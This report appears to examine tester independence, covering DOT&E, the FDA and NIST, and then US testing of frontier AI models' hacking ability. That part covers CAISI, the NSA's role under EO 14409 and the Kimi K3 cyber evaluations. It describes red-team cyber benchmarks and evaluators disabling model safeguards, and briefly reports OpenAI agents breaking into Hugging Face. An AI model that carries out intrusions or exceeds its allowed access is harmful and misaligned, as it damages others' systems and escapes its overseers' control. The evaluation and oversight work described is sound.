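### The law protected the office better than its staff

Hegseth could not abolish DOT&E, but he could make it much smaller. Research on the survival of federal agencies helps explain why he could not abolish it, but it mostly leaves out cuts to an agency's size.

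Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, followed 423 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 250 of them, or 59 percent, were gone. Lewis estimated how several features of an agency's design affected its survival, holding other factors constant:

- Agencies that bypassed the usual White House review of their budgets had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for other agencies.
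- Agencies whose leaders had to come from more than one party were more than twice as likely as others to last that long.
- Creation by statute, rather than by executive action, added 20 to 30 percentage points to an agency's chance of lasting fifty years.
- Fixed terms for leaders raised that chance from about 25 to 35 percent, though this estimate is the least certain.

Some of these features make an agency legally harder to abolish. Fixed terms and party-balance rules hardly do, yet agencies with them still lasted longer. Lewis argues that Congress has less reason to abolish an agency with some insulation from the President because such an agency stays closer to what Congress wants. This is plausible, but Lewis assumed that these agencies' policies were closer to Congress's preferences and did not measure it. Congress may also give the most insulation to the agencies it values most, and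 those agencies would last longer anyway.

The explanation fits DOT&E fairly well, because Congress created the office to get more candid information about weapons and defended it in 1994 and after the 2025 cuts.

However, Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it disappeared or lost its identity. An office like DOT&E that loses at least half of its staff still counts as a survivor in such data. The research is therefore good evidence that a statute helps keep an office in existence, but it cannot show whether the office can still do its job.

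A gate can also outlast the agency that operates it. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, notes that when Congress abolishes an agency, it usually transfers the agency's functions to another. In 1995, for example, Congress replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission with a board inside the Department of Transportation. If Congress replaced a tester in the same way, the gate might end up inside the user's own department.

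The law professor Rachel Barkow argues in *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010) that lawyers focus too much on whether a President can dismiss an agency's head, and too little on features such as the agency's funding, its leaders' qualifications and its relations with other agencies. One of her examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which could send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time but still went decades without an increase after inflation.

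An agency that collects its own fees depends less on annual budgets, but the fees can give it a reason to please the firms that pay them. Barkow describes two federal banking regulators that were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. Banks could switch regulators fairly easily, so the two competed for their business by blocking state consumer protection laws that would otherwise have applied.

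The laboratories that test cryptographic modules face a similar temptation. NIST's own fees carry less of this risk because vendors that sell to federal agencies cannot take their modules to a rival program. Fees are therefore a reasonable way to fund a tester if the companies paying them cannot choose their tester.

Barkow writes about pressure from industry, but her point about money applies even more strongly to DOT&E, whose trouble came from its own department. A Secretary of Defense can order a cut to the office's budget himself, without having to lobby for it as an industry would.

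### When does a faster route save the rule?

All three testers faced complaints about delay, and each has a faster route for some products.

The FDA's emergency authorization worked best. The 2017 compromise made it available in more kinds of military emergencies, but the FDA still judges each product.

The Pentagon's middle-tier route protected independent testing least, because DOT&E does not oversee most programs on it. The route would be less of a threat if DOT&E oversaw them all, with shorter tests where necessary.

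The CMVP's protections held in part when it issued interim certificates. NIST still reviewed each module, and the certificates expired. NIST also set a cutoff date for submissions, so vendors could not plan on an easier review for later products.

A faster route seems to preserve the separation between tester and user if the tester still judges every product that takes it. An expiry date also helps, but only if someone finishes the full review. The FDA's emergency authorization of dried plasma, for example, did not quickly lead to full approval.

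### Do vendors and patients protect the tester?

People who depend on a tester's approval have a reason to defend the tester. A vendor that has paid for a certificate would not want agencies to buy from competitors without one. Patients and doctors rely on the FDA because they cannot run their own trials. DOT&E has fewer allies. Soldiers benefit from its tests but are poorly placed to lobby for the office, and a company that sells weapons gains little from a critical report.

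Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, makes the most ambitious version of this argument in *Reputation and Power* (2010), which presents the FDA's reputation as the main source of its power and also one of the main constraints on it. He told the Harvard Gazette that the public finds this reputation compelling because "people believe that the agency has kept them safe" (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010). In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he distinguished the FDA's "gate-keeping" power to veto a drug from its power to give companies orders and from a third kind, which he called conceptual.

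The 2017 dispute gives this theory some support. The Pentagon could claim to know more about war, but five former FDA commissioners could credibly say that the Pentagon's advisory panel would not know how to judge a drug. Barkow adds that Presidents look for scientific expertise when they choose an FDA commissioner, so they have less room to choose on loyalty alone.

Concern for its reputation may also explain why NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG after researchers described the trapdoor, but within days of the Snowden reports advised against using it. The reports provided new evidence, so reputation was probably not the only reason.

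But a theory based on reputation can explain too much, because it fits whether the FDA resists pressure (to protect its reputation for safety) or gives way (to protect its reputation for helping patients). *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the history but found the book less useful on "what makes regulators tick".

Outsiders who depend on a certificate help keep the requirement in place but may not keep it strict. Vendors want the CMVP to keep its veto, but they also want quick approvals. Many patients wanted the FDA to approve aducanumab despite its advisers' doubts. The FDA's most important allies in 2017 were members of Congress rather than patients or drug companies.

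### What the law now says about dismissal

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court took away much of Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a President could dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not accuse them of any of these, but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

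On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so officials who use that power must answer to the President, who must be able to fire them at will. The FTC uses that power, since it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in federal court. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on dismissal, and she predicted "chaos" for agencies and lower courts.

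The ruling leaves several questions open, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026):

- **Other commissions:** Dozens have similar protections, which are now on weak legal ground.
- **The Federal Reserve:** On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for the central bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow one, which found that the administration had not let a governor argue her case.
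- **Lower-ranking officials:** The Court did not decide whether a President can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. Its reasoning might also affect civil servants' job protections.

*Slaughter* changes little for the heads of the three testers, because the President could already dismiss the FDA commissioner, the director of NIST and the Director of DOT&E at will. The law requires the President to give Congress the reasons for removing a Director of DOT&E, and this duty probably survives, since it does not limit whom the President can fire.

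The open question about civil servants could matter more, because they do most of the testers' work. But existing job protections did not help much at DOT&E, because Hegseth eliminated positions through a reorganization and did not have to show that anyone had done a bad job.

The ruling has a larger effect on testing bodies Congress might create in the future. Congress can no longer count on being able to protect the members of a new commission from dismissal if the commission decides what private companies may sell. Protection might be easier to defend for a body that only tests and reports, because the Court said that not every office Congress creates necessarily has executive power.

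A commission without secure terms may offer little protection. In Lewis's data, an agency with a single head was about three times as likely to last fifty years as a commission, other things being equal. Commissions did well only when they had features such as fixed terms and party balance. These figures come from a time when *Humphrey's Executor* was still law.

Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could require Senate confirmation for more officials, reorganize agencies, or stop a commission from acting without a minimum number of members. Such a minimum would keep a President from running a testing commission with one loyal member. But if the commission had a veto gate, a shortage of members would also stop all approvals, and the companies and agencies waiting might ask Congress to remove the gate.

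Roberts quoted an earlier opinion that freedom from presidential oversight often brings "increased subservience to congressional direction". Consistent with this, Lewis found that agencies with such freedom last longer, probably because Congress likes what they do. The Court saw this subservience as a defect, but it may be an advantage for a tester whose user is part of the executive branch, because Congress is the main authority outside the user's chain of command.

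### How far can three cases go?

Three testers are too few to show which protection matters most. The FDA is outside the Pentagon, has a veto, is much older than DOT&E and has far more public support. Any of these differences could explain why it kept its authority over military products. The two disputes also differed, since the Pentagon wanted a new legal power in 2017 and a smaller DOT&E in 2025.

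Party politics is a less likely explanation for the different outcomes, because Donald Trump was President and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in both years. Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk when one party controlled both branches, but that was the case during both disputes.

The cases are also well known because something went wrong in public. The comparison would miss a case where a user persuaded a tester to soften a report and nobody leaked it. It would also miss a tester whose independence was so secure that nobody attacked it. Adding less famous separations would help, such as Congress's decision to split the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

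The larger studies do not fill this gap. Lewis studied hundreds of agencies but measured only whether they survived, and the FDA and NIST's predecessor were founded too early to be in the data. The Gujarat trial measured honesty directly, but its auditors worked for private plants rather than government departments. A better study would follow the same tester before and after a change. The 2025 cuts at DOT&E make such a study possible, but flaws the smaller office misses may not show up until troops have used the weapons for years.

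## Who tests frontier AI models for hacking ability, and who uses them?

Two federal bodies judge how dangerous an AI model could be as a hacking tool. A small center inside NIST tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Since June 2026, the director of the NSA has set the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, although the agency can also use such models for its own spying.

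### What a hacking test measures

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can find and exploit software flaws or carry out an intrusion. A good public example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NIST center then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

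The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own computers. The two institutes published their findings on July 23, before the weights were due.

Carnegie Mellon University developed the first test, ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, to turn into working attacks. The model does not have to find the flaws. It gets credit for milestones such as crashing the program, reading and writing memory it should not touch, and taking control of what the program does next. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

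Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither model reached the last milestone, a completed attack, on any of the flaws, so both scores reflect only partial progress.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. This one, called The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest without help.

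| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws turned into full attacks, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds once could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average step reached is a better guide.

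UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network used in the test was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure there was a route through it.

The institutes also combined results from many tasks into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91 percent chance. Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

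The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results show that the American models were more capable, but an ordinary customer might have found Kimi K3 less likely to refuse to help with an attack.

An evaluation also applies only to the version tested, much like a certificate for a cryptographic module. *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of testing by UK AISI, the British institute. UK AISI's later results include a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The newer version completed the range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. UK AISI notes that such jumps can happen without a new model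 release.

The Army has a problem when a tank fails its test, but an AI model that does very well on a hacking test gives the agencies that protect networks a reason to worry. The same result gives the agencies that attack networks a reason to want the model.

### The center in the Commerce Department

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading companies.

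In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. FedScoop reported that the new name dropped "safety" but that the institute's main job appeared mostly unchanged. The center stayed inside NIST and became the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, according to NIST (2025).

It changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

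The center got much wider access to models in May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part through a task force, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

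Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the agreements from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first led to an error page and later to the center's site. A copy of the announcement is still available from NIST.

The center does not use AI models to break into computers, so it is well separated from the users who would, but it is less separate from the industry. Its official mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because it had a similar mix of duties.

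### What the June 2026 order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for testing AI models' hacking ability. The departments were the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

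Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director sets this threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Department of War officials. The Commerce Department must be consulted about the system as a whole but not specifically about the threshold, so its center, which had already done more than 40 evaluations, has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

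The wording is not entirely clear on whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models pass it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets it to mean the director decides about individual models. The NSA shares the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order asks for "appropriate" limits on how the government may use a model it gets early, but does not define them or rule out operational use.

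Trump rejected an earlier draft, which had a 90-day period, hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. White House adviser David Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

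The section ends by stating that it may not be read to authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. The order therefore creates neither a veto gate nor a report gate. A developer can release a model without showing it to anyone, and the model might come out before the NSA has finished assessing it.

The assessment is less voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, summed up the arrangement for developers: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label has few legal consequences under the order, but it could cause a company to lose customers or face other government action.

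The government soon showed it had stronger tools. The week after Trump signed the order, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the company had to turn the model off. The administration later lifted its restrictions. A developer deciding whether to join a voluntary program would reasonably consider this episode.

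The order also moves authority back toward the NSA. NIST stays in charge of civilian computer security standards, but the order puts the NSA's director above NIST for AI models, much as Reagan's 1984 directive did for those standards.

### Which agencies are users as well as testers?

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA is one of those agencies, so Trump had now told it to both judge and adopt the models.

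In late August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which models the agency already had, or whether any developer had supplied one before release. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running it inside a government system, or testing it for security.

The best evidence of what the NSA does with the models comes from current and former officials who spoke to the *New York Times*. They said the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks, and was also evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The second use is still a kind of testing, but presumably to learn whether the model would help American spies.

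Cyber Command has spoken more openly about its plans. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said it was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, even "an open-source made-in-China model" if its operators wanted one. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) adds that the NSA, which would use Mythos Preview for attack, already had access to it in April, as did the Commerce center. CISA, whose main job is defense, did not have access then.

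| Body | Part in the testing | Use of the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Its director determines the threshold | Experimental use of Mythos, according to officials |
| Cyber Command | No role that the order names | Building systems to run many suppliers' models |
| CISA | Shares responsibility for the benchmark | Helps civilian agencies, hospitals and utilities get defensive tools |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility for the benchmark | Leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs |
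| Commerce center | Runs unclassified evaluations | No known use in operations |

Several of these bodies both test and use the models, but their interests differ. CISA and the Treasury want the flaws a model finds to be fixed, while the NSA can gain from leaving some open.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government also tests the models of Anthropic, a company it is fighting in court. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

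In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold another designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

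Meanwhile the NSA, part of the Pentagon, negotiated exceptions with Anthropic and kept using Mythos. It seems to have valued the model's abilities more than it feared the supplier. The restrictions on foreigners' use also affected the agency, since parts of it temporarily lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

The executive order assigns the benchmark to the Secretary of War, "through the Director of NSA", so the department that called Anthropic a risk is also responsible for deciding whether Anthropic's models are dangerous. There is no evidence that the dispute has affected any assessment, but an outsider would have trouble detecting such an effect because the benchmark is classified.

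### What did the center stop publishing?

On June 9, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

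Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish its findings "to the extent possible". His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's expertise but argues that open findings help the whole research community. Budd also pointed out that the center's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

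After that, the center published assessments only of Chinese models. CAISI finished its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8 and released it on July 17. It published its Kimi K3 assessment six days later, and then one of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. The center's list of updates on the NIST website has no assessment of an American model after the June order.

However, the list had no evaluations of American models in the year before the order either. From the renaming in June 2025 until the pause, the models the center publicly assessed were Chinese, including several from DeepSeek. The last evaluation of an American model on the list was done jointly with the British institute, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. The pause therefore did more to prevent possible reports on American models than to end a regular series. Officials may have exempted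 Chinese models from the pause or lifted it for them, but they have not published the instruction.

The Associated Press was too broad when it said, in a widely published November report, that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Besides the Chinese assessments, the center has released a paper on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. It is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

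American models still appear in the reports on Chinese ones, but mostly for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models. Such reports help people choose between Chinese and American models, but they contain little information about the risks of the best American ones.

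The center has some good reasons to treat the two groups differently. American developers give it unreleased models in confidence, while anyone can download GLM-5.2. A detailed report on a new model could also show attackers which model to try first. But these reasons do not justify withholding results on every American model already on sale, and the British institute publishes results on several of them.

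### The framework that the public cannot read

The government finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not publish the text. Officials had previewed the framework with a selected group of technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

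The White House did disclose one large exception in August, when it told major developers that the program would not cover open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Cairncross told a security conference the same day that he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI.

The exception is hard to defend on security grounds. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, and users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. A test before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for one the developer can still switch off. The center can assess open-weight models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it can only warn people. The exception does spare small developers a process they might not be able to afford.

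More than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen. They argued that secret rules favor the largest companies, which have seen them. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* offers the counterargument that a published framework would tell adversaries what the government checks, though the administration had not made that argument publicly. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who runs the review, how long it takes and what its results lead to. NIST publishes its standards for cryptographic modules in far more detail than that.

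On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents.

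The secrecy makes it hard to judge how the system works in practice. Kosiba's remarks in August did not establish that the program was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it.

### Who runs the center now?

The White House has gained influence over the center, which remains in the Commerce Department. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to help manage the center. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information.

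In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money.

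Both could happen, but an informal reporting line is a bad sign for independence because no public document sets its limits. DOT&E's Director also answers to the head of a department, but a law specifies what the Director must report and to whom.

The center was also less able to resist because it had little leadership of its own. It hired a director in April, but the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, in addition to his main job.

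Its budget is $10 million a year, less than 3 percent of what DOT&E had before the 2025 cuts. A center this small depends heavily on developers for access and on other agencies for classified expertise. The order is unlikely to help, since it provides no new money and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would get.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same technical work on a budget about eight times as large, or roughly $80 million a year. It has tested frontier models since November 2023. It has several sets of cyber tests, including narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and has used them to track how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models.

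The British institute publishes results on American models by name. For example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Since the pause, the institute has told the American public more about the hacking ability of American models than the US government's center has. It can do this partly because American companies voluntarily give it access, which they could presumably withdraw if they disliked the publicity.

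The institute belongs to the government's science and technology department, so it is separate from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Like the NSA, GCHQ combines spying with defense, and its defensive arm is the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute has had ties to GCHQ since it began as a taskforce in 2023, when its first progress report listed the director of GCHQ among its advisers.

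Such advice gives the testers access to people who know how real attacks work. Advising is a much weaker role than the NSA's in the United States, where the agency's head sets the threshold and the civilian testers have no guaranteed right to comment on it.

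## Should the NSA judge the models it may want to use?

The NSA should help test AI models for hacking ability, but it should not be the only body that sees the results. It knows more about real attacks than any civilian agency, but it also has more to gain from keeping what it learns secret. Before the June order, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a May *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

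The government could leave the job with the NSA, give it to the civilian center in the Commerce Department, or have an outside organization check the NSA's work.

### The case for the NSA

Judging a hacking tool takes skilled hackers. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to "red-team" the best models, which means probing them as an attacker would. Tens of thousands of people work at the compound that houses its headquarters.

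The agency also knows what real targets look like. Nobody defends the simulated networks in the public tests described earlier, so those tests cannot show whether a model would get past an alert security team. The NSA protects the networks that carry American secrets and studies those of other countries, so it can build more realistic tests. Mythos reportedly proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy for American cybersecurity from the think tank CSIS. A tester without security clearances could not run that test.

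Keeping the questions secret can make a test more reliable. If they are public, a developer may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. Testing in secure buildings also makes it harder to steal an unreleased model.

The best recent evidence in the NSA's favor comes from a scare over encryption. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Commerce center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. On December 2 the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had thought. VandeHei reports that the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had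 expected, and gave them specific guidance. NIST also has cryptographers, but they presumably know less about codebreaking because so much of that work is classified.

VandeHei gives no source for the claim that only the NSA can do this work, and it may be too strong. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the Commerce center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

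### The case for a civilian tester

A civilian center has no use for the attacks a model produces, so it loses nothing when software makers repair the flaws those attacks exploit. It can also publish its methods, so outside researchers can find mistakes in them.

The June order is much less open. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, the technology policy advocate quoted earlier, called it "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Ropes & Gray also warns that giving a model to an American spy agency could cause foreign developers trouble with their own governments. A civilian tester would probably worry those governments less.

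Intelligence agencies can still get access to models when a civilian body does the testing. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute.

The American center is much weaker than the British one, even though a loan has raised its funds this year to about $15 million. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company took the model offline in June, but that its findings appeared to have little influence on the government's decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their recent models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center.

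Some House members have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Moving it to the War Department would separate it from industry promotion but put it in the same department as the NSA and Cyber Command.

### Who could check the tester?

One possible checker is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research institution that a contractor runs with federal money. Each FFRDC has a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), the usual presumption is that this relationship gives the center deep knowledge of the agency's needs and still lets it offer independent advice.

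In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors under the June order. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

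Under the proposal, NIST would also consult with the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a model before its general release. There are no public criteria now, although early access to a powerful model could give a company a large advantage over its competitors.

The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. This report has a different concern, which is that the NSA may want to use the models it judges. If NIST set the threshold and the NSA applied it, the Federation's objection would be largely answered, but the NSA would still be judging models it may want. The Commerce center has no use for the models, but the Federation's objection would still apply if the center did both jobs.

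An FFRDC could probably catch the NSA's technical mistakes, but it might find it harder to challenge the agency's interests. The Federation considers it an advantage that its candidates already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark, but this also means they would be checking their own clients. In 2025 a single notice ended all of IDA's work for DOT&E, so these centers know how quickly the Pentagon can end their work.

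A different sponsor would reduce this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. CSIS suggests creating an organization, possibly an FFRDC, that would study models after their release, with access to their weights and training data.

Private evaluators are independent of the NSA but depend on developers. METR, one of the best known, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that September that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI tightly controls access to its unreleased models. Evaluators may publish some findings, such as those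 about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restrict what they can say about the rest.

METR's findings may be right despite these terms, but a developer can stop inviting an evaluator that embarrasses it, much as a vendor can take its next cryptographic module to another laboratory. The government could instead choose and pay the evaluator, much as the Gujarat reform did for pollution auditors, and require developers in the voluntary program to give that evaluator access.

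### What lawmakers have proposed

In his June letter about the Commerce center's publications, Senator Budd (2026) also asked the White House to let the center and the NSA work together, but he did not ask it to reduce the NSA's role. The two agencies cooperate to some extent. In October, they and others jointly published advice on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wanted a larger change. In a letter of October 13, 2026, they urged the administration to have the Commerce center lead development of AI safety and security standards. The center, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories would become federal testing sites, and universities and private evaluators could also take part. The NSA would help develop standards and test facilities for defensive tools.

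Cantwell had already argued at a hearing that federal agencies, including the laboratories and their nuclear security experts, must lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The laboratories are a sensible choice because they have technical skill and long experience of keeping secrets, and they are outside the Pentagon.

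The recipients of the October letter included Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House's "AI czar". He oversees the NSA, so he may not be eager to move its work elsewhere. Both letters are only requests, and it is unclear whether the White House answered either.

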